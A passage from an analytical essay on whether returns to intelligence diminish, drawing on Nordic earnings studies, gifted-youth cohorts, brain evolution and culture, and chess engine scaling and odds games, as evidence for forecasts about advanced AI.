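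Terviö's test data include 80 per cent of Finnish-born men in the relevant birth years, whereas the Swedish sample includes about 9 per cent of the men who entered the labour market in the period studied. The rule that excluded so many men from the Swedish sample could have removed able and less able top earners at different rates, though whether it did is unknown.

persistentruminator proposes that career stage reconciles the studies. Graphs in the Swedish paper show the relation at two, ten and twenty years into a career, and by the twentieth year, he argues, ability still rises with pay even among top earners. Able people may spend longer in training and overtake others late. But the main Swedish result already averages earnings over eleven years around the age of 40, almost exactly the ages of 35 to 45 that Terviö used, so career stage cannot account for much of the gap.

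It is also possible that the Swedish labour market really does reward ability differently at the top, but Terviö could not think of a mechanism that would make Sweden so unlike Finland. Other Swedish evidence is mixed. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2015), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, matched the test scores of more than a million Swedish men with records of who later ran a company. Chief executives scored above the population average, and the gap was wider in larger companies, which suggests that ability still matters near the top. But Bihagen, Nermo and colleagues (2017), in *Elite mobility among college graduated men in Sweden*, found that relatives in elite positions raised a graduate's chance of joining the elite, while cognitive ability mattered only to a limited extent.

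Keuschnigg and colleagues have apparently not published a reply. The most informative next step would be to run one analysis on all three countries, using the same income definitions and inclusion rules, and Bratsberg and colleagues have released a replication package that could help with this. If the Swedish plateau remained, it would reflect something about Sweden rather than differences in method. To learn about returns to ability, researchers would also need to plot the Swedes' average income at each level of ability.

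### Is there a level that is good enough?

Other studies correctly start from ability and follow people to their outcomes. In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) tested the popular idea that ability stops helping, or starts to do harm, above an IQ of 100 or 120. They looked at work, education, health and social life among 48,558 participants in four long-running studies: two American youth surveys, the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study and the British Cohort Study.

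Most outcomes either improved with ability in a straight line or barely changed with it. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained, on average, only another 0.1 per cent of the variation, and the few larger bends did not recur across cohorts or survey waves. There was no sign that high ability was harmful or that it stopped helping above some threshold.

As in the study of intelligence and depression, an average as small as 0.1 per cent is weak evidence against a bend near the top. Suppose an outcome rises steadily with ability, at a rate that would give a correlation of 0.4, and then stops rising at an IQ of 130. Adding a squared term to the straight line would explain only about an extra 0.02 per cent of the variation. If the plateau began at 120, the squared term would explain about an extra 0.2 per cent. The observed average therefore cannot rule out a plateau that begins at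 130, and researchers would have to analyse the most able people separately to test for one convincingly.

In *Ability-Performance Relationships in Education and Employment Settings*, Arneson, Sackett and Beatty (2011) tested the "more-is-better" hypothesis, that performance keeps improving with ability, against the "good-enough" hypothesis, that it stops improving above some threshold. The writer Malcolm Gladwell had popularized the second view in his 2008 book *Outliers*. The study used four data sets covering 170,286 people, according to NeoAcademic's *Gladwell Was Wrong* (2011). The largest contained scores on the SAT, a college admission test, and first-year grades for over 150,000 students at 110 American colleges. Two more contained students' school-age test scores and later college grades, and the fourth contained American soldiers' aptitude scores and ratings of their job performance.

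The researchers first checked that scores were not bunched at the top of the tests. They drew a smoothed curve through each set of data and tested for a bend, first across the whole range and then using only people more than one standard deviation above the mean. They also split the range into four bands and compared the slopes. In all four sets of data, performance rose with ability across the whole range, and the slope was often steeper at the top than at the bottom.

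That is strong evidence against a threshold within the range these tests cover. The evidence that the curve steepens is weaker. Students admitted with low test scores tend to have other strengths, like the experienced recruits in the hiring example, and this should flatten the lower part of the curve. A reader of NeoAcademic suggested that high scorers may work harder at intellectual tasks, because people generally put more effort into what they are good at. In that case, some of the extra performance at the top comes from effort. Grades, like ability scores, have no natural unit, so the steeper slope doesn't necessarily mean that gains in knowledge grow.

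### A case where returns do shrink

Ganzach, Gotlibobski and colleagues (2013), in *General Mental Ability and pay*, found the opposite shape for pay. They studied 4,591 Americans who worked more than 35 hours a week in 1993 and had taken an aptitude test in 1980. They modelled the logarithm of hourly pay using each person's ability, the complexity of their occupation, the square of each, and the product of ability and complexity. Including the product allows pay to rise more with ability in complex jobs than in simple ones.

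Ability had a stronger effect on pay in occupations that demanded more abstract or creative work. But in jobs of equal complexity, the effect shrank as ability rose. For a worker of average ability who earns $20 an hour in a job of average complexity, the estimates imply that one more standard deviation of ability adds $2.44 an hour and the next adds $1.22. The researchers checked whether employers' pay bands might have caused this by capping the best workers' wages, but pay within occupations had a long upper tail and no sign of a cap.

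Returns to ability diminish for someone who stays in the same kind of job, but they may hold steady for someone free to change jobs. Abler people tend to move into more complex jobs, which is one way ability pays. If each standard deviation of ability also moves a worker half a standard deviation up the scale of job complexity, the same estimates imply that the first standard deviation of ability adds $4.65 an hour and the second adds $5.00.

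The finding also depends on the statistical model. When the model left out the product of ability and complexity, the squared term for ability, which measures the bend, was a third as large and not statistically significant. Adding all the curved terms and the product raised the share of variation explained only from about 26 to 27 per cent. Ganzach and colleagues expected a small effect. They point out that an earlier study of 36,614 workers tested each occupation separately, and that its samples, which averaged 210 people, may have been too small to reveal a slight but consistent bend. Arneson and colleagues did not find such a bend in soldiers' job ratings, so the shrinking returns may come from how employers set pay rather than from how well people work.

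### What income leaves out

Ganzach and colleagues defend pay as a measure of performance, arguing that competition should, over time, bring it into line with what each worker contributes to an employer. If a firm underpays a worker, a rival can profit by hiring her at a higher wage, and if it overpays her, it will eventually let her go.

Competition does not always keep pay in line with ability. In *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, Michael Böhm and colleagues examined the large rise in financial salaries over recent decades. In Swedish records they found no improvement in the talent of finance workers, on average or at the top, and a higher market price for talent could not explain the rise. They concluded that finance workers were receiving growing rents, meaning pay above what is needed to attract people of the same ability.

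Even under perfect competition, pay would match only what an employer gains. A scientist whose discovery saves a million lives may earn a professor's salary, while a trader can grow rich by buying shares seconds before somebody else, which adds almost nothing to the world. Some very able people also choose interesting work over well-paid work. If that choice becomes more common as ability rises, the income curve will flatten even if achievement keeps rising just as steeply.

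Income can also make returns look too steep. If two lawyers compete for every large case in a city, the slightly better one may win most of them and earn ten times as much as her rival. Contests like this could partly explain the steep upper end of the Finnish and Norwegian curves, so the steepness does not prove that ability has rising returns in the work itself. And if everyone in the city became equally more able, nobody's earnings rank would change, however much their work improved. Comparisons between individuals therefore cannot measure that improvement.

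## Exceptional people and other species

Forecasts about AI concern abilities beyond the human range, but conscription tests cannot even distinguish among the most able people. Two other kinds of evidence cover a wider range of ability. Psychologists have followed exceptionally high-scoring children into middle age, and biologists can compare humans with other animals. The differences in ability between species are much larger than those between people, but much harder to measure.

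### Differences within the top one per cent

IQs in the top 1 per cent run from about 137 to over 200, more than a third of the whole range. School tests hide these differences because most children in this group score close to full marks. In 1971 the psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which used a harder test to measure them. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) reports that almost all the children first had to score in the top 3 per cent on an ordinary school test. At 12 or 13 they sat the SAT, four or five years before American students normally take it. Few of them had studied algebra, so the mathematics section mainly tested their reasoning.

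The study recruited successively more able groups and asked them about their careers 20 years later.

| Group | Years of selection | Average maths score (men, women) | Doctorate by age 33 (men, women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 1972–74 | 537, 505 | 26%, 21% |
| Top 1 in 200 | 1976–79 | 567, 519 | 31%, 32% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 in maths | 1980–83 | 729, 732 | 50%, 60% |

About 1 per cent of Americans earn a doctorate, including degrees in law and medicine. The most able group included only 24 women, so the figure for women is imprecise.

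These groups also grew up in different years and places, which could explain part of the pattern. Lubinski, Benbow and Jonathan Wai therefore compared people within each of the first two groups. The top quarter had averaged 620 on the maths section and the bottom quarter 455. Two decades later the top quarter was ahead on every outcome: doctorates, income, patents, and tenure at one of the 50 highest-ranked American universities.

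Differences in schooling do not fully explain this. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* followed 1,586 people from the top 1 per cent for more than 25 years. Among people with the same highest degree, whether a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate, those with higher maths scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or scientific publication.

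Benbow and Lubinski (2009), in *Extending Sandra Scarr's Ideas About Development*, report that about 7 per cent of 2,409 participants held a patent, compared with 1 per cent of Americans. Eighteen participants had tenured or tenure-track posts in science, technology, engineering or mathematics at a top-50 university. They had averaged 697 in maths at 13, and the lowest score among them, 580, was higher than the scores of more than 60 per cent of participants. If differences in score within the top 1 per cent didn't matter, the chance that all 18 would come from the top 40 per cent of participants would be less than one in 14 million. Children's interests explain some of this, because those with stronger verbal than mathematical scores tended to choose other fields.

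A reader commenting on Stewart-Williams's post *The IQ threshold hypothesis* raised a different objection, which comes from the writer Erik Hoel. In one of the project's studies, 95 per cent of participants had received academic acceleration, such as skipping a grade or taking courses early, so the researchers were not simply observing what able children would do unaided. This weakens comparisons with the general population. It matters less for comparisons within the group, since nearly everyone had such help, though the highest scorers may have had more. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems*, a 2021 review, says that random samples also show differences within the top 1 per cent, so the result does not depend on who entered a talent search. But much of the long-term evidence comes from one project and a small circle of researchers.

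Lubinski and Benbow conclude that, other things being equal, more ability is always better. That rules out a threshold above which extra ability stops helping, at least in the range they studied, but the benefit of each increase could still shrink. An extra 100 points on the maths section went with about 16 more doctorates per hundred men between the first two groups in the table, and about 12 more between the second and third. The difference is well within sampling error, and the SAT has no natural unit, so the table doesn't show whether the benefit shrinks.

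Ability was also far from sufficient. Lubinski and Benbow compared their 1-in-10,000 group with graduate students in leading American science and engineering departments. By their mid-thirties, 19 per cent of the participants who had qualified on mathematics held a patent, compared with 27 per cent of the graduate students, who had already chosen fields where patents are common. In a later follow-up of the two less selective groups, *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) found that only 4.1 per cent had tenure at a major research university about four decades after the test, though this is far above the rate for Americans in general.

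### Why rare successes can climb so steeply

Finnish records show a similar pattern in a whole population. *Living the American Dream in Finland* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2016) matched patent records with conscripts' test scores. Terviö reports that, in a later version of the study, about 7 per cent of men with the highest visuospatial score became inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of men below the median.

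How much of this the researchers attribute to ability depends on how they treat education. In a version quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017), IQ accounts for 66 per cent of the variation the model explains and parents' education for 16 per cent. When the 2016 version included each man's own education, education accounted for 82 per cent of the explained variation and IQ for 17 per cent. Including a man's own education understates the effect of ability if able people become inventors by first becoming engineers, but leaving it out overstates that effect if education also helps people of equal ability.

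A sevenfold rise looks like strong evidence against diminishing returns, but rare outcomes can rise steeply for a purely arithmetical reason. Suppose that each standard deviation of ability adds 0.4 standard deviations to a person's capacity to invent. The rest of that capacity depends on interest, persistence and luck. A person becomes an inventor only if the total exceeds 2.33, a level that one person in a hundred reaches. For someone whose ability brings their expected capacity to m, the chance of becoming an inventor is

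1 − Φ((2.33 − m) / 0.92)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point and 0.92 is the spread of the other influences. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation with diminishing returns, so that successive steps in ability add 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 to capacity.

| Ability, in standard deviations above the mean | m, constant returns | Chance of inventing | m, diminishing returns | Chance of inventing |
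|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6% | 0 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.8% | 0.4 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 4.8% | 0.7 | 3.8% |
| 3 | 1.2 | 11.0% | 0.9 | 6.0% |

With constant returns, the chance of inventing rises about eighteenfold. With diminishing returns it still rises tenfold, and each step adds more than the one before (1.2 percentage points, then 2.0, then 2.2). This is because few people of average ability are near the threshold for inventing, while a much larger share of abler people are just below it, so the same small gain in ability lifts more of them over it.

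The Finnish curve and the records of precocious children are therefore compatible with diminishing returns in the underlying capacity. But the steep curve is the right one for studying the number of inventors. It also flattens eventually, because a group in which nearly everyone succeeds has little left to gain.

### Terman and the threshold for creativity

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the psychologist Lewis Terman, who began following 1,528 children in 1921, most of them Californians with IQs in the top 1 per cent. None won a Nobel Prize, but two boys he had tested and rejected, Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, later won the prize in physics. People often tell this story to show that intelligence beyond some level contributes little to greatness.

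The numbers do not support that lesson, because Terman's sample would probably have included no winners even if high intelligence were essential for a Nobel Prize. Suppose that Terman's generation contained 40 million Americans, that 40 of them won a Nobel Prize in science, and that all 40 were in the top 1 per cent for intelligence. Then one in 10,000 people in that top 1 per cent would have won. Among 1,528 such children, the expected number of winners would be 0.15, with an 86 per cent chance of none.

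The two rejections are more informative, but mainly about the test. Lubinski and Benbow point out that Terman used a highly verbal version of the Stanford-Binet intelligence test, and argue that a test of mathematical reasoning would have identified both men. They think today's talent searches similarly miss about half of the people in the top 1 per cent for spatial reasoning, because the searches don't test it.

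According to the threshold hypothesis, creativity rises with intelligence only up to some level, often put at an IQ of 120. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, review the evidence and find little consistent support for it. Several of the studies that reported a threshold were small, and the thresholds they reported differed. Larger studies mostly found none. Joy Paul Guilford, the psychologist who popularized the idea, could not confirm it in his own data.

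Much of this research measures creativity with tests of divergent thinking, in which people might list unusual uses for a brick. Wai and Brown report an average correlation of 0.25 between these tests and intelligence, rising to about 0.40 after correction for measurement error. The correlation between intelligence and creative achievement in the general population is only 0.16, but most of that research uses a questionnaire on which people report their own achievements. Neither measure provides much evidence about the kind of discovery forecasters have in mind.

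Some researchers make the weaker claim that intelligence is necessary for creativity but not sufficient. They find that people with below-average scores in childhood rarely become notable creators, and that many people with high scores don't either. The calculation about inventors produces the same pattern without any threshold in ability. Almost nobody at the lowest levels of ability succeeds, and 89 per cent of people three standard deviations above the mean still fail. To support a true threshold, researchers would have to show that the chance of success stops rising with ability, but the studies of precocious children found that it keeps rising.

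### From chimpanzees to humans

The gap between the ablest people and average people is small beside the gap between people and chimpanzees. Eliezer Yudkowsky has made that larger gap central to his case against sharply diminishing returns. He developed the argument in a long report of 2013, which appears in the collected debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson being an economist who expects a slower and more widely shared rise of AI. Laid out step by step, the argument runs roughly as follows:

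1. A human brain is three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same design.
2. The two lineages separated only six or seven million years ago, and natural selection did not become a cleverer designer in that time.
3. Humans have vastly more power over their environment than chimpanzees do.
4. This power comes mainly from the greater intelligence of individual humans.
5. So, over this range, a moderate increase in brain brought an enormous increase in power.
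6. Nothing suggests that returns collapse just above the human level, which is simply where evolution had got to when civilization began.

Few people dispute the first three steps, and most of the disagreement is about the fourth. The evidence for the fifth is a single case, which is unrepresentative because only a species that had benefited enormously from its intelligence would be able to study the question. The sixth is an extrapolation with some force, since it would be a coincidence if returns ran out exactly at the human level, but it doesn't show how far above that level they continue.

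### What brains cost

An adult's brain makes up about 2 per cent of body weight and uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest. Natural selection favours a larger brain only if the extra tissue helps survival and reproduction more than it hinders them. The long growth of our ancestors' brains therefore suggests that the extra tissue brought a net benefit, despite the energy it used.

This does not mean that each addition was worth more than the last. Suppose that successive additions to a brain bring benefits of 10, 6 and 3 units, and each has drawbacks of 5 units. Growth stops after two additions. If better wiring then doubles every benefit, the third addition brings 6 units and becomes worthwhile, although each addition still brings less than the one before. Yudkowsky similarly takes the growth in brain size as evidence that the marginal benefit of a larger brain was rising, presumably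 because the wiring improved, and warns against treating that growth as a direct measure of how intelligence increases with size.

Longer lives could have had the same effect. Econlib (2005) describes the economist Arthur Robson's argument that hunter-gatherers could never have recovered their investment in slow-growing children if they had died as young as chimpanzees do. If a larger brain takes 15 extra units of food to grow in childhood and brings in one extra unit in each adult year, an animal with ten adult years ahead loses five units overall and an animal with 25 gains ten, even though the brain is equally useful in both.

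It is also unclear why human brains stopped getting larger after reaching roughly their present size at least 200,000 years ago. Further intelligence may have achieved little, or mothers may have been unable to give birth safely to babies with larger heads and families unable to feed them. AI developers have to pay for electricity and chips instead, so the point at which brain growth stopped is a poor guide to where they will stop.

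### Neurons, rivals and mates

Brain size is a crude measure of computing power. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted neurons by dissolving brain tissue and tallying the cell nuclei in samples of the liquid. They found about 86 billion in the human brain, 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, which handles most reasoning and planning. A chimpanzee has an estimated 6 or 7 billion in the cortex. An elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as ours and holds about 257 billion neurons, but fewer than 6 billion of them are in the cortex.

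These counts support Yudkowsky's case in one respect. Humans have only two or three times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, so the increase that has to explain human power is even smaller than brain size suggests. But long-finned pilot whales appear to have about twice as many neurons in the neocortex as humans, and they have built nothing, though they also lack hands and cannot light fires underwater. Either the arrangement of neurons matters as much as the number, or intelligence needs a suitable body and environment before it brings much power.

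Natural selection may also have enlarged brains for reasons unrelated to mastering the environment. If people mainly used their intelligence to outmanoeuvre rivals or attract mates, each increase could have greatly benefited the individual while leaving the group no better at finding food. In 2018 the biologists Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner compared such explanations in a mathematical model. The model best matched human brain and body size when people faced ecological problems, such as obtaining food, 60 per cent of the time, cooperative problems 30 per cent of the time, and competition between groups 10 per cent of the time. This result favours problem-solving over rivalry as the explanation. But in a model González-Forero published in 2024, brains expanded without any direct selection for size, as a by-product of selection on fertility. If that is right, the growth of the brain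 is much weaker evidence that the benefits of extra intelligence outweighed its drawbacks.

### How much of the work did culture do?

About 12,000 years ago, before farming, the world had perhaps five million people. It now has more than eight billion. Population is only a rough measure of power, but by that measure most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees opened up during those 12,000 years. Human brains stayed much the same over that time, while culture, the stock of skills and knowledge that people learn from one another, grew.

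People without the right cultural knowledge can be helpless. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a local fern, but apparently did not prepare it in the way that makes it safe as a staple food. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses their deaths to argue that human success depends less on individual problem-solving than on inheriting solutions that no one could have worked out alone.

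Experiments with young children suggest the same thing. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right on problems about space, quantity and cause. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children got about 74 per cent right and the apes about half that. Human adults would easily beat chimpanzees on the physical problems too, but adults have had years of both brain growth and teaching, so that comparison could not separate the effects of the two.

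A small improvement in learning from others can have a very large effect. Suppose that each generation passes on a share r of its skills and invents n new ones. The stock of skills stops growing when losses equal inventions, at

S = n / (1 − r)

If people invent one new skill per generation and pass on half of what they know, the number of skills they have settles at 2. If they pass on 90 per cent, it settles at 10, and at 99 per cent it settles at 100. If they lose nothing, it grows without limit. An ape species that became slightly better at copying could end up with a far richer culture, even if it was no more inventive than its ancestors.

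But culture cannot be the whole explanation. Chimpanzees had the same 12,000 years and did not start farming, and those raised in human homes do not learn physics. Human brains made it possible to accumulate culture, which then made those brains far more productive. Because each multiplies the effect of the other, human power can't be divided into a share due to brains and a share due to culture. Yudkowsky's fourth step is therefore too strong, but so is the claim that individual intelligence hardly mattered.

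### What each reading predicts for AI

If achievement depends mostly on individual intelligence, a more able AI system should achieve much more than a less able one even when both work alone with the same library and tools. This lead should keep growing as ability rises well past the human level. If far more able systems achieved only slightly more under those conditions, that would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's view.

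If human success came mostly from culture, AI systems owe much of their rapid rise to absorbing in months what people took thousands of years to write down, a gain they can make only once. They also copy their skills perfectly, so they have already made the improvement in transmission that changed human history. In the formula, r has reached 1, and the stock of knowledge now grows only as fast as n, the rate of new discovery. On this reading, adding systems that share their results should matter more than making each one more capable, and a brilliant system working alone should achieve little.

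Researchers could test three predictions by giving strong and weak models the same unsolved problems, with and without access to what other models have found. On the individual reading, the gap between strong and weak models should be wide in both conditions. On the cultural reading, access should help more than strength does. If intelligence and culture multiply each other, strong models should gain more from access than weak ones, which would widen the gap.

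## Games, where skill can be measured exactly

A tester can change one thing about a chess program, or engine, such as how much time it has for each move, then run a thousand games and count the results. Nobody can rerun human evolution with slightly larger brains for comparison. Chess also has no dice or hidden cards, and its rating system covers everyone from beginners to engines that no human can beat.

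### How Elo ratings work

In chess a win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. The Elo system predicts a player's average score from the difference between two ratings. A player rated d points above an opponent should score, per game,

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. The higher-rated player's expected score rises to 0.76 with a lead of 200 points, 0.91 with a lead of 400 and 0.99 with a lead of 800. Players gain points when they score higher than the formula predicts and lose points when they score lower.

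In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Regan lists ratings of about 2200 for a master, 2400 for an international master and 2500 for a grandmaster, and notes that Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014. The best engines now have ratings of about 3600 or more. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so a rating describes how a player does against a particular pool of opponents. Engines earn their ratings against other engines, so those ratings are only loosely comparable with human ones.

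Chess engines have shown that even the best human players were far from perfect. In the 1970s Ken Thompson, who built the engine Belle, computed perfect play for the four-piece ending of king and queen against king and rook. His tables showed that the defender could often move the rook safely away from the king, though experts had believed the two had to stay close together, and could hold out for up to 31 moves. In 1978 the grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win this ending against Belle and failed. After much study he tried again and succeeded on the last of the 50 moves the rules allow.

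### Doubling the search

To measure how much extra thinking improves play, testers play an engine against a copy of itself that has half as much computing time, then convert the score into Elo points. Thompson did this with Belle by letting one copy look one move further ahead than the other. According to Regan, Thompson first found a steady gain of about 200 points for each extra move by one side that the program looked ahead. In a second experiment, he and Joe Condon found smaller gains beyond a depth of seven.

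In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos ran a much larger series with the engine Houdini 3. He limited the number of positions each copy could examine per move and doubled that limit twelve times, starting from 2,000. The table shows five of the twelve matches, with results for the copy that searched more.

| Positions per move | Wins | Draws | Losses | Average score | Elo gain |
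|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 against 2,000 | 77% | 16% | 7% | 85% | 303 |
| 128,000 against 64,000 | 52% | 38% | 10% | 71% | 156 |
| 1,024,000 against 512,000 | 40% | 51% | 8% | 66% | 115 |
| 4,096,000 against 2,048,000 | 31% | 61% | 9% | 61% | 79 |
| 8,192,000 against 4,096,000 | 29% | 64% | 7% | 61% | 78 |

Houdini's first six doublings added 1,363 points in total and its last six added 635, so the gain per doubling shrank. Each doubling also uses twice as many extra positions as the one before, so returns per position would have diminished even if the gain per doubling had stayed constant.

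In a similar test of Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, a copy with 90 seconds for the whole game rated only 14 points above a copy with 45 seconds. That match had just 100 games, too few to tell 14 points from zero or from 30, but other tests also found that strong engines gain little from extra time. In 2021 the chess site rebel13.nl doubled the thinking time of eleven engines from 8 to 16 seconds a move. Stockfish 14, among the strongest, gained 24 points, while Fruit 2.1, about 1,000 points weaker, gained 112.

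Extrapolating from such curves has a poor record. Regan describes two teams that used self-play around 1990 to forecast how strong deeper search would make chess engines. Hans Berliner's team concluded that deeper search would not produce world championship play in the foreseeable future without more chess knowledge. Feng-hsiung Hsu's team expected a rating of 3400 from a search 14 or 15 moves deep (counting each side's moves separately). Hsu's engine became Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but played far below a 3400 level.

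### How draws hide skill

Nearly everyone who studies chess believes that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as researchers have proved for checkers. If that is right, a player who makes no serious mistakes cannot lose, however good the opponent is. As engines improve, they make fewer serious mistakes, so a better opponent has fewer to exploit. Houdini's results fit this explanation. The copy that searched more lost between 7 and 10 per cent of its games throughout the series, while its share of wins fell and its share of draws rose.

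Elo ratings reflect less of the difference in skill as draws become more common. Suppose two engines play 100 games, and the better one wins ten and draws the rest. Without losing a game, it scores 55 per cent, which the Elo formula converts into a lead of 35 points. With two wins and 98 draws, the lead is 7 points.

Leaving out draws shows how much of the flattening they cause. Hair did this for the engine Gaviota in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* With draws counted, the gain from a doubling fell from 194 Elo points at 2,000 positions a move to 124 at 128,000. Without them, it fell only from 265 to 245. The same calculation on Laskos's results for Houdini gives a fall from 416 points to 247. Draws therefore explain most of Gaviota's decline but only part of Houdini's, which was measured over a much wider range.

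Whether a measure of skill should count draws depends on its purpose. A measure of tournament success has to count them, because a draw scores half a point less than a win. But there is good reason to leave them out when testing whether a longer search still finds better moves.

Almost all games between the strongest chess engines now end in draws. *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2*, posted by Uski in November 2025, reported two matches of 100 games between Stockfish 17.1 and its next development version. With a minute per side plus 0.6 seconds a move, 98 per cent of the games were drawn, and with twice the time, all of them were. Uski announced that chess was solved, but another forum member rightly replied that nobody had come close to a serious attempt at solving it. The draws don't prove that the play was perfect, because two nearly identical engines could overlook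 the same mistakes.

People have predicted too early that chess engines would stop benefiting from deeper search. According to rebel13.nl, some predicted in the 1990s that all games would end in draws once engines could search 14 moves deep. Stockfish 14 searched about twice that deep and still scored only 33 per cent against a copy of itself with sixteen times as much time.

### Is there a highest possible rating?

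If a strong engine can avoid losing some of its games against any opponent, there is a limit to how far anyone's rating can exceed the engine's. Regan works this out in seminar notes from the University at Buffalo, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025). Suppose Stockfish 17, with a little randomness added so that nobody can prepare for its exact moves, could score at least 25 per cent against every possible opponent, for example by drawing half its games and losing the rest. Under the Elo formula, an opponent who scores 75 per cent is 191 points better, so no player could have a rating above the 3800s. Regan thinks the assumption is plausible, but nobody can test an engine against every possible opponent.

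Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, puts the limit near 4000 on similar grounds. Laskos fitted a formula to Houdini's shrinking gains and added them up to infinity, which gave a higher limit of 4870. Another forum member did the same sum using Laskos's simpler rule of thumb for those gains and got between 4540 and 4590. The two formulas fit the measured gains about equally well, but their limits differ by about 300 points because the formulas diverge almost entirely beyond the range of the data.

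The ceiling also depends on which engines play each other. In the forum discussion *Real engine ELO* (De Billoëz, 2026), the tester John Kominek described an experiment in which each version of Stockfish played only against itself once its search passed a certain size. The ratings of versions 10 and 11 climbed past 4000 and showed no sign of levelling off, while those of versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off near 3600. Yet version 15.1 would easily beat version 10 in a match, so a researcher who looked only at the ratings would have been wrong about which engine was better. The newer versions could secure draws from some of the opening positions in the test, so even a copy with far more time could not gain a large rating lead over them.

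A perfect player might not have a high rating. If it chose at random among the moves that keep a draw, it would draw with nearly everyone and end up close to the average rating of its opponents. To beat weaker players, it would have to choose the moves they are most likely to answer badly.

Regan expects the limit to be higher in Go than in chess, since in Go each player makes over a hundred moves and a tiny difference can decide who wins. So some of the flattening in chess comes from the ease of drawing and would not carry over to a game without it.

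### Computing time is not ability

In all these tests, the engine stays the same and only its computing time changes. Computing time is a resource, so the curves combine the first link, from resources to ability, with the second, from ability to performance. They show that an engine gains less from each further doubling of its computing time, but a more intelligent engine might use the same time far better.

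Comparing different programs comes closer to testing ability. Regan cites a 2014 experiment in which a current engine on a smartphone decisively beat a ten-year-old engine on hardware fifty times faster. A decade of better design therefore made up for more than five doublings of computing power. The experiment doesn't show whether the next equal improvement in design would make up for as much.

### Playing without a rook or a queen

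If draws are a problem, testers can start from an unbalanced position. Chess players have long done this by playing at odds, where the stronger player begins without one of their pieces. In ordinary chess, a queen is worth about nine pawns, a rook five, and a bishop or knight three. Testers can use these handicaps to measure how much material superior skill can replace.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the writer titotal describes playing Stockfish 14 with some of the engine's pieces removed. He estimated his rating at about 1100, which gave him roughly one chance in 1.3 million of winning a normal game. He won nine games out of ten when Stockfish played without its queen, and about half when it lacked both bishops. When it lacked a rook, he needed about 20 games to get a draw and 30 more to get a win. He lost every game when it lacked only a knight.

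At queen odds, he tried to avoid large blunders and exchange pieces whenever he could, since each exchange made the extra queen count for more and left Stockfish with fewer ways to set traps. He concluded that there will always be some shortage of resources too great for any intelligence to overcome, and used this to question whether a superintelligent AI would be sure to defeat humanity from a weak position. He also suggested a weakness in his test, which is that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at rook odds by choosing positions that an amateur would find difficult.

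Volunteers then built engines that did this, starting from Leela Chess Zero, a free engine that uses a neural network to judge positions. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, by Kaufman and his collaborators, explains how they trained it for handicap play. One network, missing a piece, plays 100,000 to 500,000 games against another network that imitates human players. The two never swap sides, so the first learns both how to play with the handicap and which good moves people tend to miss.

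Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* describes an early version of its odds-playing program that, when it gave up its queen, played at about the level of an 1800-rated user of the website Lichess. By December 2025, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, a person needed to be close to international master strength to break even with the program in blitz, where each side has a few minutes for the whole game.

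Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports three matches in 2025 against the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world. The table combines these matches with results from Jerusalem, online blitz, and a prize challenge described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

| Leela plays without | Speed | Opponent | Result for Leela |
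|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Blitz | Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| A rook | Blitz | Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Blitz | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A rook | Slow, 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move | Players averaging 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| A queen, while the opponent lacks a knight | Blitz | Jeffery Xiong | Lost 14–20 |
| A queen | Bullet, about a minute each | Nakamura | Drew the match |

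Grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games in the prize challenge at the slower of the permitted speeds. Only Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, finished ahead. The next best, an international master, lost 25 to 32, and most of the others scored far below half.

Leela did much worse at rook odds when its opponents had more time. Its results correspond to a rating of 2909 in blitz and 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. The engine always played quickly, running up to twelve of the Jerusalem games at once on a home computer, so nearly all of the gap of about 600 points comes from people having longer to think. Ordinary human play also improves by about 500 points from blitz to slow chess, on the usual estimates.

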